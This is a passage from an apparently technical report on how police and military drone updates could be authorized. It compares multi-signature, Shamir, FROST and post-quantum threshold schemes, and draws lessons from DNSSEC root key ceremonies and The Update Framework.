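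Undoing the freeze was much slower. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that by 8 May token holders had voted, with 90.96% in favour, to release the ether to a recovery fund. Bankless estimated that the remaining formal process would take another 35 days. According to Unchained, a federal court in New York had also barred the DAO on 1 May from moving the ether. Families with more than $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea had requested the order, arguing that the ether was North Korean property.

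### How an armed state differs

Waiting periods protect a rollup's users because those who distrust an upgrade can move their money elsewhere before it takes effect. People watched by a police drone have no such option, so delaying a drone update would help them only if someone with the power to stop it did so during the delay.

Security councils also defend mainly against outsiders, who have to hack, bribe or threaten the key holders. A government can also appoint the holders, pay them, withdraw their security clearances or prosecute them. Holders in other countries would be harder to pressure, but few armed forces would let a foreigner block their updates. Thousands of independently owned computers enforce Arbitrum's nine-signature rule, whereas a state owns its drones, so it can open them up and try to replace the trust anchor.

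Outsiders can also check a council's work, because its transactions are visible on a public blockchain and a proof system can establish whether a rollup has processed its transactions correctly. Military updates are usually secret, and there is no comparable proof that a drone will refuse an unlawful order.

A state could still adopt L2BEAT's way of counting. If the minister gives orders to both the police and the inspectorate, those two keys count as one, and the minister needs just one more holder to reach three signatures. Raising the threshold to 4 of 5 would force the minister to find two more. But it would also shrink the blocking group to two, so the minister could stop any update alone, including one that repaired a malicious change. Keeping the threshold at three and giving the inspectorate's key to somebody the minister does not command would also force the minister to find two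 more holders, without letting the minister block updates alone.

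## Choosing how the approvals are combined

With five key holders and a threshold of three, the designer still has to decide whether the police drone will check three separate signatures or one. Three holders can produce a single signature by putting together the pieces of one split key and signing with it, or by computing the signature jointly while the pieces stay apart. These methods differ in what a thief has to steal and in what investigators can find out afterwards.

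### Counting separate signatures

In a multi-signature scheme, three of the five holders each sign the update with their own key, and the drone counts the signatures. (It has to count holders, or one holder could sign three times.)

The holders never exchange secrets. They can sign days apart and in any order, and each can use a different make of HSM. However, the drone needs code to count the signatures. Many devices already in use accept exactly one signature from one key, and some have that check permanently fixed in a chip.

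### Rebuilding a split key

If a device accepts only one signature, a single private key must produce it, but several people can each hold a piece of that key. The standard method is Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic uses remainders modulo 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

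f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each holder gets one other point:

- holder 1 gets (1, 10)
- holder 2 gets (2, 2), because 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- holder 3 gets (3, 5), because 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

For holders 1 and 2, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8 in one step, so the slope is 3 modulo 11. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, and stepping back twice from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. For holders 1 and 3, the change is −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

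One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through (1, 10), but for every possible secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one slope that fits, so no amount of computing power can narrow down the secret. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

Holders can also recover the secret as a weighted sum of their shares. Holders 1 and 2 have shares 10 and 2, and their weights are 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which leaves the secret, 7, as the remainder after division by 11. The weights depend only on which holders take part.

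To sign an update, someone has to enter the holders' shares into one machine, which then has the entire private key. An administrator or malware that copies the key can sign any later update without the holders' approval, and the holders have no good way to confirm that the machine deleted the key. Rebuilding the key therefore brings back the single point of failure that the split was meant to remove. The DNSSEC root reduces this risk by splitting access to an HSM that keeps the whole key inside. Secret sharing is better suited to backups, which people rarely need to open.

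### Signing without rebuilding the key: FROST

A threshold signature avoids the problem because each holder calculates with its own share and sends only the result. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies one of the best-known methods. The RFC comes from the research arm of the internet standards community and is not a standard.

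FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which work with powers of a fixed number. A small example uses powers of 2 modulo 23. These repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares. If the private key is 7, the public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Recovering 7 from 13 is easy here, but no publicly known method makes this practical on ordinary computers for numbers as large as those in real systems.

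**Key generation.** The specification doesn't say how to generate the key, except in an appendix on using a trusted dealer. A dishonest dealer could keep the key, so it is safer for the holders to create it together. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a way to do this without a dealer, and the key generation commonly used with FROST has the same core. Each holder secretly picks a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Suppose the lines are 2 + 5x, 9 + x and 7 + 8x. Their sum is 18 + 14x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 11. Holder 1 has the points 7, 10 and 4, which add up to 21, so its share is 10, as before. The key is 7, but this time nobody has ever known it. The holders also publish commitments to their lines, so each can check that the points it received are consistent.

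**Nonce commitments.** Suppose holders 1 and 2 will sign. Each picks two nonces, which are secret random numbers used only once, and sends a coordinator 2 raised to each nonce, modulo 23. Holder 1 picks 4 and 2 and sends 16 and 4. Holder 2 picks 5 and 1 and sends 9 and 2. They can do this before they know what they will sign.

**Signature shares.** The coordinator sends both holders the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder hashes these with the public key to compute both holders' binding factors, say 3 for holder 1 and 2 for holder 2. Holder 1 then combines its nonces into 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and holder 2 gets 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. The binding factors tie the nonces to this message and this group, which stops an attacker from combining pieces of several sessions into a forgery.

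Anyone can combine the public commitments in the same way, which gives R = 18. Hashing R, the public key and the message gives a challenge, say c = 4. Each holder then adds its combined nonce to c × weight × share:

- holder 1: 10 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 90, which leaves 2
- holder 2: 7 + 4 × (−1) × 2 = −1, which is 10

**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the two results, 2 + 10 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The signature is the pair (18, 1). The drone checks that 2¹ equals 18 × 13⁴ modulo 23, and both are 2. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 6 would have produced the same signature.

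| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Key holder | Its own share and nonces, the message, who else is signing | The other shares, the whole key |
| Coordinator | The message, the commitments, the signature shares and so who signed | Any key share or nonce |
| Drone | The update, one signature and one public key | Who signed, or that more than one party did |

According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 holders cannot forge a signature, provided the holders created their shares securely. But reusing a nonce can expose the key, so holders who prepare nonces in advance must make sure that restoring a computer from a backup does not bring back used ones.

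One bad signature share also makes the whole signature invalid. The coordinator can work out which holder sent it and try again with another holder. The coordinator chooses the message, so a holder who signs without checking it gives little protection.

### Which method suits which device

Ed25519, a widely used signature method, is convenient for comparing the options, because FROST can produce signatures that existing Ed25519 checkers accept.

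| | Separate signatures | Rebuilt key | FROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the device | Must store five keys and count | None | None |
| Size for 3 of 5 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Work for holders | Each signs once, at any time | Bring shares to one machine | Two rounds of messages |
| Replacing a holder | Every device needs a new list | New shares, same public key | New shares, same public key |
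| Does the update show who approved? | Yes | No | No |

Signature size and verification speed hardly matter for a drone. An extra 128 bytes is negligible in an update of many megabytes, and checking three signatures usually takes a fraction of a second. Both matter more for a tiny sensor on a slow radio link.

The ease of replacing holders is a better argument for FROST. The holders can issue new shares of the same key, even to new people, without contacting any drone. They can also refresh their shares in case someone has stolen one. If they add the line 4x to the earlier example, the secret stays 7 and the shares become 3, 10 and 6. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new share, also 10, gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 10. The protection depends on holders deleting their old shares, since any two old ones still give 7. With separate signatures, a stolen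 key remains useful until every drone has a new list.

However, the drones also cannot detect a change of holders. Three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme could reissue the key to three officials in one ministry without changing the public key. With separate signatures, the holders would have to send every drone a new list of keys, which an inspector could read.

Investigators face a similar problem after a malicious update. With separate signatures, the file identifies the three keys that approved it, so a court knows whom to question first, although a holder may say that someone stole the key. A FROST signature doesn't show who signed. The coordinator can keep a record of who took part, but a faction that runs the coordinator can delete it. Hiding the signers would do little to protect holders who refuse, because whoever asked for the signature knows who refused. Separate signatures are therefore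 the better default for new police or military equipment, and FROST is most useful for devices that can check only one signature.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large quantum computer could break RSA, Ed25519 and FROST. NIST's main standardized replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, whose security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An ML-DSA signer computes z = y + c × s, where s is secret, y is a random mask and c comes from a hash. This looks like Schnorr, but the quantities are long lists of numbers and z must stay small.

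It also must not reveal s. If y is a random number from −10 to 10 and c × s is 3, then z lies between −7 and 13, and a z of 13 would reveal that c × s is at least 3. The signer therefore publishes z only if it lies between −7 and 7, and otherwise starts again with a new mask. Within that range every value is equally likely for any c × s from −3 to 3, so z reveals nothing about c × s. A real signature contains over a thousand such numbers, and all must pass. Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, puts a single signer's chance of success at about 20–25% per attempt.

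Splitting this calculation is hard because Shamir's weights can be large. In the earlier example, one of the weights for holders 1 and 3 was 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11. ML-DSA works modulo 8,380,417, so a weight can be in the millions, and multiplying a holder's contribution by it makes the result far too big. The holders must also decide together whether to discard each attempt, and one of the checks uses a value that would let an observer recover the key.

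Kao's proposal, from January 2026, has the holders create the mask jointly, as Shamir shares of the same kind as their key shares. Each holder's contribution is then a point on one combined curve. The weights come in only at the end, when the large numbers cancel and leave a small z. The result is a standard 3.3 KB signature that unmodified checkers accept. In Kao's tests, a 3-of-5 group needed between about 6 and 22 milliseconds of computation for a valid signature, depending on which of three profiles it used:

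- P1 relies on secure hardware. A protected coordinator makes the final checks, so the holders must trust that nobody can see inside it.
- P2 replaces the hardware with multi-party computation, a way to calculate a result from private inputs without revealing them. Keeping contributions hidden requires at least two honest holders among those signing. If three holders sign and a faction controls two of them, that guarantee no longer applies.
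- P3+ gives the checks to two computing parties and assumes that at least one is honest. Holders can respond within a window of, say, five minutes, which suits people who need time to read what they are approving.

All three profiles still need a trusted dealer to create the key shares. Kao lists two other schemes, by del Pino and Niot and by Celi and colleagues, that need no dealer and also produce standard signatures. They only support thresholds up to six, which is enough for the drones, so they look like a better starting point.

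Signatures built only from hash functions, such as the NIST standard SLH-DSA, are even harder to split. Porechna cites a proof that holders would have to run the hash function inside a multi-party computation, which would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

In Porechna's own design, from July 2026, each holder approves with an ordinary signature and also contributes to a threshold seal. The holders prepare two secret numbers in advance, k₁ and k₂, and share them by Shamir's method. The seal is k₁ × x + k₂, where x is a hash of the operation they are approving. The checker requires both enough signatures and a correct seal, so a thief with three signing keys but no shares cannot get an operation approved. Moving a holder to a new signature algorithm only requires registering a new key.

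This works less well for drones. Approving an operation reveals the holders' shares of k₁ and k₂, so each pair is safe to use only once and the checker has to record which pairs have been used. Porechna designed the system for custody of digital assets, where a blockchain can keep that record. A drone that was switched off during an update would still treat the pair as unused. Someone who had stolen the same three holders' signing keys could then use the revealed shares to seal a different update for that drone. The drone would also need new checking code, so it might as well count separate signatures.

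NIST has not standardized any of these threshold schemes. In January, NIST (2026) called for detailed proposals, which will lead to a public analysis and a report that may recommend next steps. By mid-October, researchers had presented 60 previews, including FROST, three versions of threshold ML-DSA and two hash-based schemes. NIST has not yet set deadlines for the full submissions.

### Replacing an algorithm before it fails

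*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both have brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

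Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include Ed25519 and the versions of FROST in RFC 9591.

A threshold gives no protection if somebody learns to compute private keys from public ones. The drone's trust anchor contains all five public keys, so an attacker who reads it could then produce all five signatures. The holders' shared algorithm is a common point of failure, as a shared employer or make of HSM would be.

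Newer algorithms carry some risk too. In July, researchers at Anthropic significantly weakened HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). In November, the company shared a new quantum attack on the type of lattice behind ML-DSA. CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA this way. But it expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that schemes are quick to replace. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises owners of systems that already sign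 software with ML-DSA to change nothing for now.

Long-lived equipment is the hardest case, because a drone bought next year may still be flying in 2040. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they cannot patch. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

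To change signature algorithms, a drone needs new checking code and new public keys, which normally arrive in an update signed under the old algorithm. The operator therefore has to make the change before the old algorithm is broken. After that, an attacker can sign a replacement too, and the drone can't tell which is genuine. Once the change is complete, the drone must stop accepting the old keys. A drone stored in a warehouse during the months this takes will miss the change and may need a technician to update it by hand.

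If the code that checks signatures is fixed in a chip, the manufacturer has to build in a second signature algorithm from the start. The drone should then require signatures under both, since a drone that accepts either one is only as safe as the weaker algorithm.

Separate signatures also let the holders use different algorithms. In a 3-of-5 scheme where no more than two holders use the same algorithm, an attacker who breaks one algorithm can forge at most two signatures. But a faction that also controls another holder could then produce the required three. Having every holder sign with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA prevents this, because forging an approval would require breaking both. With the smallest SLH-DSA signatures, three such approvals would take up about 34 KB, which a drone can easily store.

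## Creating the keys in a ceremony: the DNSSEC root

Whichever signature method the key holders choose, someone has to create the private keys, and anyone who copies a key while it is being created can forge signatures for as long as devices trust it. ICANN has held ceremonies since 2010 to prevent this for the DNSSEC root key, and several things have gone wrong in that time.

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a short file that lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .ru. DNSSEC lets a resolver, the program that looks up names for a user, check the answers it gets. The root key signs a list of keys, and a key on that list signs the root zone. The root zone contains a hash of .com's key, and the .com zone contains a hash of example.com's key. The resolver needs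 only one trust anchor, the public half of the root key, to verify the whole chain. If a signature fails, the resolver returns an error instead of an address.

### Two keys and two organisations

The root key is a key-signing key (KSK), which signs only lists of keys. A separate zone-signing key (ZSK) signs everything else in the root zone. Most zones have one operator for both keys, but for the root, ICANN operates the KSK and Verisign operates the ZSK, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's affiliate PTI does ICANN's part of the work under the name IANA. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone from having a role in controlling both keys.

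Verisign replaces the ZSK every quarter and signs the root zone with it every day. PTI normally uses the KSK only four times a year, at ceremonies where it signs the key lists for the coming quarter. It divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own signed list, and makes each list valid for 21 days so that neighbouring lists overlap. Verisign can then use these lists to run the root for the quarter while the KSK stays in the safe.

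Each HSM holds the whole KSK, so only the HSM's settings and the locks around it enforce the rule about how many people must attend. Resolvers cannot check whether people followed this rule.

### A ceremony step by step

ICANN keeps the HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and normally alternates ceremonies between them. Each site has everything needed to carry on if a disaster closes the other. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates ceremony 62 to 12 August 2026, and a photograph in Branscombe (2026), *Key change*, places it in El Segundo.

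PTI requires at least seven people in four roles to reach an HSM and start it:

| Barrier | Who must be present | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness | ICANN or PTI staff |
| Two safes | One of the two controllers for each safe | ICANN or PTI staff |
| Deposit boxes and HSM | Three of the site's seven crypto officers | Organisations outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign |

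The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community. Each has a metal key to a deposit box inside one of the safes. The box holds the officer's credential, a smart card or similar token, in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.

A routine ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. The participants pass two-factor checks at the doors, and cameras record the room. The administrator sets the signing computer's clock by hand, because the computer has no network connection.
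2. The safe controllers open the safes and the crypto officers unlock their boxes. Everyone compares the seals and serial numbers with the record of the previous ceremony.
3. The administrator puts three officers' credentials into the HSM one at a time and enters a PIN. The HSM can now use the KSK.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's request, which contains the public ZSKs for the quarter. Verisign sent it over an authenticated connection, and staff carried it to the signing computer on removable media.
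5. A Verisign representative reads the request's hash aloud as a series of ordinary words, while the others compare it with the screen. PTI requires a check through a separate channel, though its rules would also accept a phone call or a fax.
6. The signing program confirms that Verisign holds the private keys matching the public keys in the request. The HSM then signs the nine lists.
7. Staff shut down the HSM, seal the equipment and credentials in new bags and lock them away. Verisign gets the signed lists and checks them against the published trust anchor.

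The hash check in step 5 protects against someone swapping the request on its way from Verisign to the HSM. It would not catch an intruder who replaced the keys inside Verisign before Verisign computed the hash, because the words would still match.

To create a new root key, the participants generate the key pair in the HSM, and staff send an encrypted copy of the private key to the other site. PTI can also give the witnesses proof of the new public key in person, so they could compare it with the published key if ICANN later published a different one.

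After each ceremony, staff copy the logs to at least two portable devices and review them for irregularities. PTI keeps the logs on site for a year and in an archive for at least ten. The public can watch the ceremony live and read the documents afterwards. Eight days after ceremony 60, Foley (2026), who manages IANA's cryptographic keys, announced its materials. An accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign audits the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period ending 30 November 2025. These audits are good evidence that PTI follows its own procedures, but a compliance audit does not have to assess whether the procedures would stop ICANN itself.

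### The recovery shares

The crypto officers' credentials are useless if every HSM fails, so PTI keeps encrypted backups of the KSK. Another seven volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep a share of the key that decrypts the backups. Five of the seven must combine their shares to rebuild that key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

Unlike the crypto officers, the recovery holders take their credentials home in sealed bags and store them in widely separated places. They take no part in ordinary signing. To recover the key, a thief would need five of these credentials and a backup, which is locked in one of the safes and protected by the safe-room controls. The higher threshold makes recovery slow, but losing an HSM at one site is not urgent when there are others.

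### The jammed safe and the pandemic

Ceremony 40 was scheduled for Wednesday 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff found that they could not open one of the safes, and a locksmith had to drill through it. IANA lists the ceremony on Sunday 16 February. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a crypto officer's account, puts the delay from the failed lock at two days, but the ceremony slipped by four.

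Internet users noticed nothing. The ceremony was for the quarter beginning on 1 April, and PTI's deadline is 33 days before a quarter starts, so staff still had 12 days to spare when they finished. They also had a second site. The margin protected the root better than the lock did. (A safe that a locksmith can drill open is a delay for a thief as well, given enough time alone with it.)

Two months later the pandemic stopped the crypto officers from travelling. For the ceremony on 23 April 2020, officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN in advance, and staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The participants signed key lists for nine months instead of three. They did the same in February 2021, so two ceremonies covered eighteen months.

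The drawback of signing so far ahead is that a signed list authorizes Verisign's keys for particular dates, and PTI cannot easily take it back once Verisign has it. PTI's current disaster rules therefore require PTI to keep the extra signatures and release them to Verisign only when they are less than 180 days from expiring. Both operators and their executives must also consent to any extra signatures.

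The officers cooperated in 2020, and the reason for the change was obvious. Still, during those ceremonies one organisation's staff held all the metal keys that were supposed to require three outsiders. PTI allows such departures in a declared disaster if its management consents and documents them, but it does not require the crypto officers' consent.

### An abandoned key and its replacement

ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018, a year late. Some resolvers had sent signals suggesting they did not have the new key, so ICANN postponed the switch to find out why. It then hoped to change the key every three years. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, attributes the first missed attempt to the pandemic, because the officers could not travel in 2020 or 2021.

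Participants finally generated a replacement, KSK-2023, on 27 April 2023, and imported it at the other site that July. ICANN then abandoned it because the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, and the key would have outlived the supported life of the hardware (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). ICANN bought HSMs from a different company and started again with KSK-2024. Since no resolver yet relied on KSK-2023, the main effect of the mistake was a delay. The old key, KSK-2017, signed for exactly eight years, although PTI's practice statement schedules a replacement after five.

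| Date | Step in the change to KSK-2024 |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Participants generate the key in new HSMs |
| 17 July 2024 | They import it at the other site |
| 11 January 2025 | The public key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically can begin to trust it |
| 12 August 2026 | Ceremony 62 signs the key lists for October to December |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 replaces KSK-2017 in the root zone's signatures |
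| 11 January 2027 | ICANN plans to mark KSK-2017 as revoked |
| 22 March 2027 | ICANN plans to remove KSK-2017 from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Participants are due to delete the private half of KSK-2017 |

RFC 5011, the standard for updating trust anchors automatically, requires the month between publication and trust. The old key signs a list that includes the new key, and a resolver trusts the new key only after it has stayed on the signed list for 30 days. This gives the owner time to react if a thief has used a stolen key to introduce a key of their own. An update system for drones could use the same delay when it changes key holders.

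Nobody could say with confidence how many resolvers were ready. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust, and ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) says that more than 95% of these trust the new key. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, instead tried to measure affected users by placing tests in online advertisements. Its *Rolling the root key* (2026) reports that in April fewer than 20% of users behind DNSSEC-checking resolvers showed signs of trusting the new key. The article calls this result improbable. The test depends on an error message that prompts many computers to ask a different resolver, which muddles the result.

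### What happened on 11 October 2026

The switch went ahead on schedule. Under PTI's timetable, the old key signs the first ten-day list of a changeover quarter, and the new key signs the next, which begins on the eleventh day. The participants in El Segundo had prepared October's signatures in the safe room in August, so Verisign only had to start publishing the new key's signature on October 11.

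On 15 October, ICANN announced that the key change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also found no major disruption, but it described an administrator whose mail had got stuck on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older and a user whose ASUS router had only the old key. The lack of major disruption suggests that the 95% estimate was much more accurate than the 20% one.

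*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) investigates a similar router. Its latest firmware dated from 31 August 2026, nineteen months after the new key appeared in the root zone, but still trusted only KSK-2017. Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because they came from other hostnames that now failed DNSSEC checks. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers resolved all the same names. One person's tests of one router are little evidence of how many people had trouble, but they show that a manufacturer can miss a key change that ICANN had announced years ahead.

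A police force has an advantage here because it owns its drones and can check which keys each one trusts. It should do this before it retires an old key, because a drone without the new key will reject genuine updates, including security fixes.

The next change is harder. ICANN plans to generate an elliptic-curve signing key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029, according to Domain Brief. ICANN made this plan before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their cryptographic findings in December. Prince advised assuming that the findings affect elliptic curves as well as RSA, so ICANN may have to reconsider.

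### What the ceremony protects

The ceremony makes it hard to use or copy the root key in secret. An outsider would have to get into the building, the safes and the HSM. An employee would need at least six accomplices or a lot of undisturbed time, and would leave broken seals for the crypto officers to find at the next ceremony.

It is much weaker against ICANN as an organisation. The designers based their one-in-a-million target on the assumption that each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest. Under that assumption, the chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about one in 270.

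The four staff roles have to supply the rest of the protection. Suppose there is one possible administrator and one possible internal witness, each with a 5% chance of being dishonest. Each safe has two controllers, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Multiplying everything gives

0.0038 × 0.05² × 0.0975² ≈ 0.00000009, or about one in 11 million.

That meets the target, but only if the four staff members decide independently. If one executive can direct all four, and has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the risk is 0.0038 × 0.05, or about one in 5,300. If the same executive can also have the deposit boxes drilled open, the crypto officers no longer reduce the risk, and it rises to one in 20. The officers use a common PIN, so the PIN would probably not stop anyone who had three credentials.

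The same weakness limits the officers' power to refuse. An ordinary ceremony needs three of the site's seven officers, so any five can stop it by staying away. But ICANN could then declare an emergency. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives also controls PTI's practice statement and can amend it at once if it judges this necessary to prevent a security breach.

The officers can make such a step public. They know the procedures, have seen the seals, and come from organisations that ICANN does not run. If staff drilled the boxes over their objections, network operators around the world would hear about it within hours, and resolver operators could decide to stop trusting the key. This deters ICANN, whose authority depends largely on other people's cooperation. It would be less of a deterrent to a government already prepared to act openly.

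Both ceremony sites are in the United States, and APNIC's crypto officer worries that government restrictions could keep foreign officers from reaching them. The officer suggests considering additional facilities near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

Splitting the keys between two organisations gives more protection than the number of people at the ceremony might suggest. Someone who misused the KSK could approve a false ZSK and sign a false root zone, but would still have to get that zone to resolvers, for instance by intercepting their traffic. Verisign can distribute a false root zone more easily because it supplies the zone to the organisations that run the root servers. PTI could respond by refusing to sign Verisign's next keys, but Verisign's existing signed lists could last for months, and letting them expire would break name lookups for everyone who checks signatures.

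During a ceremony, the crypto officers see public keys and hashes. None of the people at the ceremony can approve the contents of the root zone for the coming quarter, because it does not exist yet. The crypto officers' attendance lets Verisign sign whatever the root zone contains for the next three months. Similarly, if the five key holders for the police drones met once a quarter to approve the manufacturer's signing key, the manufacturer could send out any number of malicious updates before the next meeting.

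### Ukraine's request in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to have the root servers in Russia shut down. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused in a letter dated 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had to remain neutral, had no power to impose sanctions, and could not disconnect a country's domains on its own authority under the international policies it followed.

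The ceremony did not affect the outcome. Participants in ceremony 44 had signed the key lists for April to June on 16 February, before the invasion, and Verisign already had the lists it needed for March. If Marby had agreed, PTI could have approved the removal of .ru and passed it to Verisign, which would have edited the root zone and signed it with the current ZSK. Nobody would have had to open a safe or call a crypto officer. Resolvers would have accepted the new root zone because it would have been genuine.

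Verisign and some of the twelve organisations that run the root servers might have objected, though PTI's practice statement gives those twelve no role in changing the data. The .ru domain stayed in the root zone because of ICANN's policy and its leaders' willingness to follow it. A different chief executive, or the same one under a binding court order, might have decided to remove it, and the ceremony would not have prevented that.

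### A checklist for authorizing updates

A ceremony for police or military updates can borrow most of the DNSSEC root's routine. Sigstore, the signing service for open-source software, livestreamed a ceremony for its own root keys. But the drones' key holders have to approve particular updates, and they need protection from the organisation that hosts them. That calls for several changes:

- **Keep the keys apart.** Each holder generates a key on an HSM that the holder controls and takes it away afterwards. The host should never have enough keys or credentials in its building to reach the threshold.
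- **Compare the public keys.** The holders read the hash of the full key list aloud, and each keeps a signed copy. An inspector later checks that list against drones picked at random.
- **Send out the update beforehand.** Holders get the files and test results early enough to examine them. On the day, each computes the hash on their own equipment, since a hash read from someone else's screen proves little.
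- **Approve one thing at a time.** Each signature covers a specific version for a specific model, with an expiry date. If the holders delegate routine updates to another key, they limit what that key can authorize and for how long.
- **Let the holders control exceptions.** Remote attendance, borrowed credentials and changes to the script need the consent of as many holders as an update does. The host's management cannot grant it for them.
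- **Plan for a missed date.** Hold the ceremony at least a month before any signature expires, and have a second site under a different authority. Check well ahead that the safes open.
- **Match keys to hardware.** Before creating a key, confirm that the manufacturer will support the HSM for the key's whole life, or that there is a tested way to move to another model.
- **Count the drones before retiring a key.** Ask every drone which keys it trusts, including those in storage, and arrange repairs for any that missed the change.
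- **Give outsiders the record.** Publish the script, the hash and the names of the organisations that signed or refused. If the update is secret, give the full recording to a court or legislative committee that the armed force and the police do not control.

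## Dividing signing power among roles: The Update Framework

The DNSSEC root uses one key every day and keeps another in a safe, so Verisign can replace the exposed key without any change on users' resolvers. The Update Framework, or TUF, applies the same idea to software updates by giving different keys different jobs and requiring more signatures where a stolen key would do the most harm.

### Planning for stolen keys

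TUF began with *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010). Nick Mathewson and his co-author Roger Dingledine worked on the anonymity network Tor, and TUF grew out of Tor's updater. Samuel and colleagues assume that an attacker already has at least one trusted key and can answer a device's requests for updates. The attacker succeeds if the device installs anything except the latest version, or if the attacker keeps it on an old version without the device detecting it.

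In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora's staff typed the key's passphrase on that server, so the intruder might have captured it. Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, got the company's systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed its signing hardware had kept the key safe, but users' computers had no secure way to stop trusting those signatures. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

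The Update Framework (TUF) defines the risk of a key as the chance that someone steals it multiplied by the harm the thief could do. A key on a networked server is easier to steal, so it should have little power. A powerful key should stay offline, and its signature should count only alongside signatures from other keys. TUF assumes that the developer's build process is secure, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

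### The four roles

A role in TUF is a set of keys with a threshold, and each role signs one kind of metadata file:

- The root role lists the keys and thresholds for all four roles, including its own.
- The targets role lists the files that devices may install, with the hash and length of each.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine files that never belonged together.
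- The timestamp role states which snapshot is the latest, in a small file that a server signs again and again.

The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends offline keys for root and targets, and allows online keys, which a server uses automatically, for snapshot and timestamp. It suggests that snapshot and timestamp files expire after a day, and root and targets files after a year. An attacker who steals an online key can therefore sign with it as often as he likes, but is still limited by the root and targets files, which he cannot renew.

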